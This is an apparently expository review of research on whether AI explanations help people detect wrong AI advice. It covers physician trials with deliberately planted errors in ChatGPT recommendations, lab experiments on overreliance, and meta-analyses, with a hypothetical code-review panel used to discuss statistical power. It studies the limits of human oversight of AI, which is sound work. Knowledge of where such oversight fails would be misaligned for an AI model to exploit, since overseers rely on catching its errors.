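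Both studies that found better resistance to wrong advice were designed to improve it. One deliberately made the AI take more effort to use, and the other showed clinicians contrasting explanations, somewhat like opposing arguments in court. One of the two also produced the gain from 78.8% to 80.9%, so the evidence for these approaches comes from even fewer experiments than it seems.

### Wrong advice from a language model

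Most participants in Jabbour's trial had not known about systematic bias, so knowing more about AI might protect clinicians. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

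Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six cases, including the three for which the flawed set gave correct advice. If the whole raw difference of 11.6 points came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. Physicians were free to ignore the advice, but about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

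The trial does not show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Another objection is that the trial may show only the effect of wrong information from any source, not an effect specific to automation. A physician might follow a wrong diagnosis from a respected colleague just as readily. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists only two groups, both with access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot rule this out.

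A control group that received the same wrong recommendations, but believed they came from a human expert, would help to settle it. Some physicians would also need correct recommendations from the supposed expert, because people may trust humans and AI differently even when both are right. The effect specific to AI would then be

(score with correct AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with correct human advice − score with wrong human advice).

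If wrong advice lowered scores by 14 points when it came from an AI and by 12 when it came from a human, only two points of the drop would be specific to AI. A fifth group with no advice would show whether physicians did worse with wrong advice than with none. Such a trial would have to be much larger than Qazi's, because with 22 physicians in each group and similar precision, the margin of error for the AI-specific effect would be about plus or minus eight points.

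The existing evidence supports the objection. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which incorrect advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert. If that holds generally, warning overseers specifically about AI will not be enough, and they will need some way to check the advice. The objection matters less for a trial of an explanation tool, because both groups would see the same AI output and only one would see the explanation.

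A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. To help them check the advice, half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with the ratings generated by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than those who didn't.

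The cues used judgments from other models to show physicians which of ChatGPT's recommendations to doubt, but didn't explain ChatGPT's reasoning. Those judgments are new information, so they could help even the ideal decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' proof, who gains nothing from an explanation of the model's own output. But planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to spot, because the researchers inserted them into otherwise sound advice. If ChatGPT made an error on its own and the three models shared it, the traffic light could be green for a wrong diagnosis.

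## Laboratory experiments on explanations and human decisions

Outside medicine, researchers usually test explanations on members of the public, who do simple tasks with known answers, such as estimating the price of an apartment. Researchers can recruit thousands of people for these experiments and change one thing at a time, but the results may not apply to experts doing their own jobs.

### Predicting a model and correcting it

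A model is simulatable if a person can work out what it will predict for a given case. Simulatability is a popular definition of interpretability, partly because it is easy to test. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the predictions of models that researchers usually consider interpretable. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to run the model rose.

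In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output also know when to distrust it. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Most had help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds the results. Some of them could see the weights (a clear model), while others saw only the prediction (a black box). This second group is the AI-only arm. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments.

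For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Participants who saw the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature black box. Everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see that weight corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. This apartment was invented and had no true price, but another unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a known sale price. People with a clear model estimated that price less accurately than people with a black box.

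A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. The researchers suspected that information overload kept people who were studying the weights from noticing the strange layout. Two further experiments support this explanation. When people estimated every price before they saw the model, those with a clear model became better at correcting its mistakes. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the clear model and the black box essentially disappeared.

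A code reviewer could make the same mistake by studying a long list of features and overlooking an odd line of code. Two simple remedies suggested by the experiments are to have reviewers read the change before they open the panel and to tell them plainly when a change is unusual.

### Proxy tasks and preferences

Predicting a model's output is a proxy task, a stand-in for the decision people would make with the tool. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a proxy task with the decision itself. Their simulated AI judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized.

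In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Most of them saw the AI's recommendations, first with one kind of explanation and then with the other.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
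| Real decision: people who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Real decision: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decision: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Scores on the proxy task did not reveal the 15-point difference in how well people coped with the AI's errors. People making real decisions also preferred and trusted the explanation that left them worse at catching those errors. People doing the proxy task preferred the better explanation, but a researcher who had run only that experiment could not have known it was better.

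Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They compared only one pair of explanations on one task, so their work shows that proxy tasks and ratings can mislead, but not that they usually do.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that predicting an AI's answer requires studying the explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can just glance at it. The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the real decision. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them consider the explanations more carefully. A company that asks reviewers to talk through the code-review panel in a usability test may therefore overestimate how carefully they would read it on an ordinary day.

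A newer experiment with explanations from a language model found a similar but less clear-cut mismatch. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. Some solutions contained a planted error. The most popular format, chosen by 26% of participants, stated a plan and then carried it out. Participants located the planted error in 57.1% of the flawed solutions in this format, compared with 95.5% in the step-by-step format. They also wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the error-free solutions that used a plan, compared with 7.7% of those that reasoned step by step.

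The gap in locating errors is too large to dismiss easily, but the other differences depend on only a few responses. The step-by-step format got 22% of the votes, so the plan beat it by 13 people to 11. The two false-alarm rates probably represent five and two mistakes out of 26, which could easily be chance. Participants' opinions also matched performance in some cases. When they rated each solution separately, they gave the step-by-step format the highest marks for being easy to understand and safe to rely on. Researchers can't tell whether opinions of a tool match performance unless they measure both.

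### More agreement without more accuracy

The parole experiment described earlier found that adding an explanation to the AI's advice made almost no difference to people's accuracy. An older and larger experiment, reported in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), reached a similar result. Its 300 participants were each given one of two tasks: judging from census data whether someone had a high income, or predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a short if-then rule explaining it.

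On the income task, the AI was right about 84% of the time, and its predictions made people more accurate. Adding the rule made no significant difference (P = 0.28). On the reoffending task, where the AI was right about 69% of the time, neither the predictions nor the rules measurably improved accuracy. Of the 200 people who saw predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the AI, and ten of them were shown no explanation.

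This experiment had 50 people in each group, enough to detect a medium-sized effect. Haag's pooled estimate of what explanations add is far smaller, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit that small.

Some of the same researchers later tested explanations written by GPT-4o on 320 people. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* compares predictions alone with predictions accompanied by neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive text. Participants could answer only after the text had gradually appeared in full, which made it harder to skip. Accuracy again did not differ significantly among the groups.

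People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation, but their accuracy didn't improve because they also followed more of its wrong predictions. If an AI is right in 70 cases out of 100, and an explanation leads people to accept three more of its right answers and three more of its wrong ones, agreement rises by six percentage points and accuracy stays the same. People also become worse at telling good advice from bad, since three is a much larger share of the 30 wrong answers than of the 70 right ones.

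An experiment in a real selection process suggests that written explanations can do some harm. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied 228 people who screened 48 early-stage innovations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the screeners were 72 experts and 156 community members, and the innovations were entries in a health equity competition. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, both groups with AI did better than the group without it, but the rationale added no improvement.

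A later version of the research is less favourable to explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. Screeners who saw rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, so they rejected more entries that an expert panel thought should advance. They also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules the AI.

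The rationales may have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed. According to a summary by the consultancy Okoone, people in both AI groups agreed with the AI about 75% of the time, compared with 54% for people working alone.

Both versions report that rationales brought no improvement over recommendations alone. The evidence that rationales did harm is weaker, because a significant gain in one group and no significant gain in the other does not show that the groups differ. The researchers also scored decisions against the opinions of four experts, who may have been wrong about which innovations would succeed.

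If the effect is real, it could be useful elsewhere. Okoone reports that the researchers think such explanations could help in fraud detection, where a company may want its staff to be quick to reject. Two earlier experiments tested explanations on professional fraud analysts reviewing online transactions. In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues found that analysts were more accurate with a model's score and an explanation than with the score alone, but most accurate with neither. Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) then made the set-up closer to the analysts' real work and found no evidence that the same kinds of explanation helped. The apparent benefit over the score alone seems to have depended on details of the first experiment's design.

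### When checking costs less than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose a reason why explanations so often failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. They argue that people choose, perhaps without noticing, between relying on the AI and putting effort into the task. An explanation can change that choice only if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task unaided. In many earlier experiments it did not. For example, estimating the calories in a photographed meal is about as hard as checking an AI's estimates for each ingredient.

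A simple formula captures the main idea. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, V the value of a correct answer, and c the cost of the easiest way to check. If checking always reveals the correct answer, it is worth doing when

c < pV.

If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking the AI's answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort. An explanation reduces overreliance when doing the task would take more effort than that and checking the explanation would take less. People will rely on the AI anyway if both take more effort, and they don't need the explanation if both take less.

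Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested the correct exit about 80% of the time. The usual explanation highlighted the AI's route through the maze, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

| What the researchers varied | People | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze | 340 | The highlighted route reduced it in the largest mazes, with no clear effect in small or medium ones |
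| Highlighted route or written directions ("left, up, right") | 340, half of them from the first study | Lower with the highlighted route; written directions were no better than no explanation |
| How obvious the AI's mistake was | 286, of whom 31 were new | Zero among the 15 people whose route changed colour after it crossed a wall |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus |

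In a fifth study, 76 people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow, and on explanations for harder mazes. Together, the results are good evidence that overreliance depends on effort and reward. In the largest mazes, the highlighted route also made people more accurate than the AI's suggestion alone did, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

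Mazes are an unusually favourable case, however, because anyone who follows the highlighted route can see for certain whether the exit is right. Most explanations don't allow such a conclusive check. A check has to reveal the mistake as well as be easy to do. The clear apartment model was simple to read, but people could not work out what an apartment was worth from knowing that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom.

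The researchers designed the explanations themselves and made sure they would show when the model was wrong. Simulated explanations are common in this field, and even the fairness explanations in the parole experiment came from a random number generator. Simulation lets researchers control what people see, but it leaves open whether a real tool would produce any visible sign when a model goes wrong.

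If this account is right, the code-review panel should help most with long changes that nobody has time to read in full. The label "skipping a check" would be most useful if it linked to the line that switches off the password check, because the reviewer could then verify the label in seconds. Without the link, the reviewer would have to search all five files, which may take as long as an ordinary review.

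People can have reasons to avoid an explanation besides the effort of reading it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers. They were keen to see an AI's predictions, but when their financial incentives clashed with fairness, they avoided explanations that might have made them face the conflict. A reviewer under pressure to ship a product might also prefer not to look at an AI's explanations.

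Other reported gains are harder to interpret. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who saw explanations judged 74% of meals correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's recommendation. But the second group had only 19 people, and the significance test appears to have treated each person's 24 answers as independent, the unit-of-analysis error described earlier. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that a language model's explanations raised accuracy by 28.97% among 20 volunteers who answered 12 questions, compared with the same volunteers' accuracy without explanations. Unless the volunteers still saw the model's answers when they had no explanations, this figure combines the benefit of the advice with that of the explanations.

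### Data scientists examining models

Most of these participants were judging single cases, and few knew much about AI. People who build models instead use explanation tools to look for faults in the model or its data, which is closer to what interpretability researchers hope their own tools will allow.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted income from census records. Six had a model that adds up separate curves, one for each input, which can be plotted. The other five had SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Everyone received a tutorial.

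The researchers had planted several faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the people with high incomes with 38, the average. This produced a sudden jump in predicted income at that age, which was visible in the plots.

| Planted fault | Data scientists who identified it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| The same employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
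| Education recorded twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

These scores are low for professionals, who were answering questions about the inputs that contained the faults. The study had no group without tools, so it can't show whether the tools helped a little, had no effect or made performance worse.

The study by Kaur and colleagues shows how interpretability tools could mislead data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed, and some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts. In the study's survey of 197 data scientists, participants tended to favour putting the model into use even when they had noticed something suspicious, and even when the researchers had altered the explanations to make no sense. This tendency was weaker among more experienced data scientists.

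In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) compared saliency maps, which are heatmaps like the ones shown to clinicians, with no explanations. The maps did not significantly help people choose the better of several models or predict how a model would respond to a changed image. Even an artificial map designed to point clearly to the answer made no significant difference. Yet people who saw the maps described the models more accurately, so the maps would have seemed successful if the study had tested only understanding.

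## Pooled estimates of what explanations add

Experiments on explanations have produced conflicting results, and many are too small to detect a modest benefit. A meta-analysis pools their results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was the first attempt to do this for explanation tools and covered nine articles. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) covered 14, and Haag's 2026 analysis covered 27 articles reporting 33 studies.

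| Analysis | Articles | Advice with an explanation against advice alone, SMD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The estimate barely changed as the evidence grew, while the interval narrowed until it just excluded zero. The three analyses share many experiments, so they are not independent confirmations. They also define explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues count a display of the AI's confidence as an explanation, whereas Haag treats it as part of the ordinary advice.

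The 2026 estimate of 0.09 comes from 7,706 participants. The advantage over people with no help is much larger, at 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76), and comes from 4,589 participants. The two estimates come from partly different experiments, but the gap is wide enough to show that most of the benefit comes from the advice rather than the explanations.

### How much accuracy 0.09 represents

On a test with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is a gain of 0.9 points (0.1 to 1.6). A reviewer judging 100 code changes would then make about one more correct decision. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with advice and an explanation scores higher than about 70% of unaided people, but only about 54% of people with advice alone.

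The conversion is approximate because the spread of scores depends partly on the length of the test. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. On a test of n questions, luck adds to the spread, and the standard deviation of the scores becomes

√(0.05² + 0.7 × 0.3 / n).

The standard deviation of scores is 11.4 points on a 20-question test and 6.0 points on a 200-question test. A one-point gain would therefore be a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.09 on the short test and 0.17 on the long one, even though the explanation helped equally on both.

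Average accuracy can also hide the cases that matter most to an overseer. Suppose 5 of 100 code changes are faulty, and reviewers catch two of them without the panel and three with it. If nothing else changes, accuracy rises by one percentage point, but sensitivity rises from 40% to 60%. Accuracy would also rise by one point if reviewers approved one more sound change and caught no extra faults. Haag's measure is the share of all decisions that are correct, so it would rise equally in both cases.

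In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations made people more likely to follow right advice or overrule wrong advice, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points depending on how the AI presented the advice. There was no evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

### Weaker studies report larger benefits

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting distorted the result. The risk was low in 17 studies and high in four, and the other 12 raised some concerns.

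| Studies included | SMD against advice alone | Gain in points, if the standard deviation is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05, not significant | 0.5 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) | 2.8 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) | 0.7 |

Many reports gave too little detail about how researchers had assigned participants to groups. Some researchers also excluded participants after assigning them, which can make explanations appear to help when they don't. For example, if researchers quiz the explanation group about the explanation and drop those who fail, they end up comparing that group's most attentive members with everyone in the AI-only group.

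The differences among the three levels of risk of bias were statistically significant (P = 0.02), but only four studies were in the highest level. In the 2024 version, high-risk studies also had the largest effect (0.38), while the middle group's effect was slightly below zero. The weakest studies therefore probably exaggerate the benefit, but it is less certain that the benefit rises steadily with the risk of bias. Haag was also somewhat lenient, rating a study as low-risk if its only problem was that it had not published an analysis plan in advance.

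Removing the high-risk studies lowers the pooled estimate only from 0.09 to 0.07, and the two intervals mostly overlap. The result is no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the benefit disappears. On a test with a 10-point standard deviation, both intervals are consistent with an average gain of between almost nothing and about one and a half points, which is the lower half of the zero-to-three-point range suggested earlier from clinical decision support.

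### Kinds of explanation and differences between studies

No type of explanation was clearly better than the others. The SMD was 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) for feature attributions, 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) for example-based explanations and −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) for counterfactuals. Only the estimate for feature attributions is significantly above zero, but the three estimates do not differ significantly (P = 0.49). The intervals for the other two types include benefits larger than the estimate for feature attributions, so the analysis neither confirms nor rules out the advantage that Ud Din and colleagues saw for example-based explanations in medical imaging.

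Haag suspects that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than what type of explanation it is. This is plausible, since highlighting the route makes a maze solution easy to check, but highlighting words may not help much in checking a legal argument. The meta-analysis could not test this directly.

A prediction interval estimates the range of true effects to expect in new settings, so a developer can use it to judge how far a new tool's effect might fall from the average. A confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about the average itself. Schemmer and colleagues estimate a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74. Haag does not report one, but a rough calculation from the heterogeneity and the typical group size gives about −0.3 to 0.5. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the second range runs from about three points worse to five points better.

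Most of this disagreement comes from a few experiments. When Haag removed the five most unusual results, I² fell from 50% to 15% and the average rose from 0.09 to 0.10. But removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more consistent, and developers cannot know beforehand whether their own tool will be one of the exceptions.

### What the inclusion rules leave out

Haag's rules excluded far more articles than they included. The final stage of selection removed 82 articles that lacked a suitable control group, 47 in which the same participants tried more than one kind of support, and 37 that did not measure decisions that could be scored as right or wrong.

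Excluding studies that test the same people under several conditions makes sense because participants may do better in the later condition through practice, and that improvement could be mistaken for an effect of the explanation. But these studies need fewer participants, since each person serves as their own comparison, which helps when experts are scarce. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with AI advice and 82.7% with explanations as well. Including such studies would not necessarily raise the average, though. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people scored 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation.

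The analysis covers only classification tasks, in which people choose between set options, not tasks such as estimating the price of an apartment. It also excludes explanations given after the decision to help people learn, and experiments in which people predict the model's output.

Haag included only feature attributions, counterfactuals and example-based explanations. That would exclude a trial of the code-review panel, which lists labeled internal features, even though the task is the right kind because reviewers approve or block each change. Haag also excluded explanations that developers use to diagnose faults in a model. The 0.09 estimate is therefore direct evidence about people who judge one case at a time with the help of highlights or similar examples. We can infer little from it about whether an auditor with days to examine a model would find a hidden flaw.

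Reviews with broader inclusion criteria have also found mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. Ud Din and colleagues' count was more favourable, but, as noted earlier, some of the improvements they counted may have come from the AI's advice rather than the explanations.

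### People and AI against the better of the two

A person working with an AI can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It used Hedges' g, a version of the standardized mean difference that corrects for small samples. The combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

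The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used similar set-ups for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
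|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, overseers will find it hardest to use the AI's advice well on tasks where it outperforms them.

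Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference in this analysis. This is weaker evidence than Haag's because the analysis mostly compares experiments with explanations to separate experiments without them, which may also have differed in their tasks and participants.

The same weakness affects a newer result that seems to favour explanations. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature on generative AI and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, from 171 effect sizes). Their advantage over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (P = 0.002). Because the baseline is unaided people, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanation. The researchers also tested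 many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as ideas for future experiments.

Keeping a person involved can be justified even when the person and the AI together perform worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing the combination with unaided people makes sense where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping if they stop the rare change that would expose every user's password.

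### Whether people learn if the AI was right

Participants in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants worked through 30 cases in one session, without practice, and were never told the correct answers. Only ten of the 74 papers included this feedback in any condition.

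The table combines the published results with further estimates from a preprint of the same work, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (2026). Each figure compares the person and AI working as a team with whichever of the two does better alone. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

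| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10), 124 effect sizes | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28), 74 effect sizes |
| Explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), 148 effect sizes | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), 24 effect sizes |

When people received explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination clearly did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When they received both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better than that baseline, although the interval includes zero. The estimated difference between these two conditions is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback was not associated with a clear difference.

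Explanations might help more when reviewers also get feedback on outcomes. A reviewer who sees the label "skipping a check" on 20 changes, and learns each time whether the change was faulty, can estimate how well the label predicts faults. Without that feedback, the reviewer can judge the label only by how plausible it seems, and a plausible label can be wrong.

But no study in the set assigned feedback at random, so something else about the studies that provided it may explain the difference. For example, their tasks may have been ones where people and the AI had complementary strengths. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each characteristic that Vaccaro's team had examined, one at a time, and the direction of the result never changed. This is reassuring, but characteristics that nobody recorded could still explain the difference. The most promising cell also has only 24 effect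 sizes, and the preprint lists just five papers that gave both feedback and explanations. In one of them, an experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, rules explaining the AI's predictions about reoffending did not measurably improve accuracy.

The feedback result also doesn't show that explanations helped, because the comparison is with the better of the person and the AI, not with the AI-only arm. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback, and test whether explanations improve accuracy more when people also learn the right answers.

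The question matters for oversight because overseers often get poor feedback. A reviewer who blocks a sound change may never learn that it was sound, and a fault in an approved change may not show up for months, if ever. A company could give reviewers practice on changes with known faults and tell them what they missed, but we do not yet know whether that would make an explanation tool more useful.

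## What a null result can and cannot show

Many experiments on explanations found no significant difference, but this does not show that the explanations did nothing. Psychologists often make this mistake when they interpret their results. For *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed a nonsignificant finding treated it as a sign that the effect did not exist.

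If a trial of the code-review panel found no difference, there would be at least six possible reasons.

| Reason | What happened in the trial | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few participants | The panel helps, but the trial was too small to detect it | A wide confidence interval that includes useful gains |
| No room to improve | Reviewers already catch almost every fault that anyone could catch | Their scores without the panel, compared with the best attainable score |
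| Nothing new in the explanation | The labels point to problems that reviewers see anyway | Whether the labels help to predict which changes are faulty, once reviewers' own decisions are known |
| Useful information goes unused | The labels reveal faults, but reviewers skip or misread them | The same test, plus records of what reviewers opened and understood |
| Losses cancel gains | Reviewers approve more sound changes but also more faulty ones | Separate results for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong |
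| No real effect | Reviewers read and understand the panel but decide no better | A narrow interval around zero in every kind of case, with the other reasons ruled out |

The reason for a null result matters because the remedies differ. If the trial was too small, a company might run a larger one, but more participants won't help if the labels contain nothing new.

### Too few participants

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant difference if there is a real one of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. With n people in each of two groups, the smallest SMD that a study can detect with that power is about

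d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 / n).

The 1.96 is the cut-off for significance, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed to pass it 80% of the time.

| People in each group | Smallest SMD detectable with 80% power | In points, if the standard deviation is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 1,940 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 6,300 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

If an explanation's true effect is 0.09, the average in Haag's latest analysis, an experiment with 50 people per group has about a 7% chance of finding a significant difference. The chance would be 5% if the explanation did nothing, so a null result is almost no evidence of whether an effect of that size exists.

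The rare significant results would also be misleading. With 50 people per group, an observed SMD must be at least 0.39 to be significant, which is more than four times the true effect. About one in nine of the significant results would point in the wrong direction.

### The smallest effect worth having

A study can't show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can show that the effect is too small to matter. Researchers must first decide how large an effect has to be to matter. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain treatment. On a 100-millimetre pain scale, it takes a difference of about 9 millimetres for patients to say they feel slightly better instead of the same.

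A company could set a threshold for the code-review panel by comparing the time it takes with the time it saves. Suppose the panel adds one minute to each review, and a wrong decision takes an average of 50 minutes of staff time to fix. Over 100 changes, the panel adds 100 minutes, so it must prevent at least two wrong decisions to make up that time. The threshold is therefore a reduction of two percentage points in wrong decisions. If some faults could cause serious harm, the company should give them much more weight and might accept a smaller reduction.

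Equivalence testing checks whether the true effect lies inside a range of effects too small to matter, here from −2 to +2 points. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, which uses two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data would be surprising if the panel raised accuracy by two points or more, and the other does the same for a drop of two points or more. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that the effect is inside the range. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the range, because a 90% interval leaves 5% at each end.

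The table shows four possible trials of the panel, again with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Reviewers in each group | Estimated gain, in points | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | −3.4 to 4.4 | −2.8 to 3.8 | None: the panel could be useful or harmful |
| 500 | 0.5 | −0.7 to 1.7 | −0.5 to 1.5 | No useful effect |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 | A real gain, but too small to be useful |
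| 200 | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | A real gain that may or may not be large enough |

The trials with 50 and 500 reviewers per group have the same estimate, and neither result is statistically significant, but only the larger trial is evidence against buying the panel. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) makes the same point with two comparisons of heart rate. Neither difference was significant, but only the comparison with many measurements could rule out a difference of more than three beats per minute.

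Ruling out small effects takes large samples. Lakens calculates that researchers need 1,713 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that an effect lies between −0.1 and 0.1, if the true effect is exactly zero. If it were 0.05, they would need about 4,900. Usually only a meta-analysis is large enough for ranges this narrow. Haag's, for example, is precise enough to rule out an average gain of two points on a test like this one.

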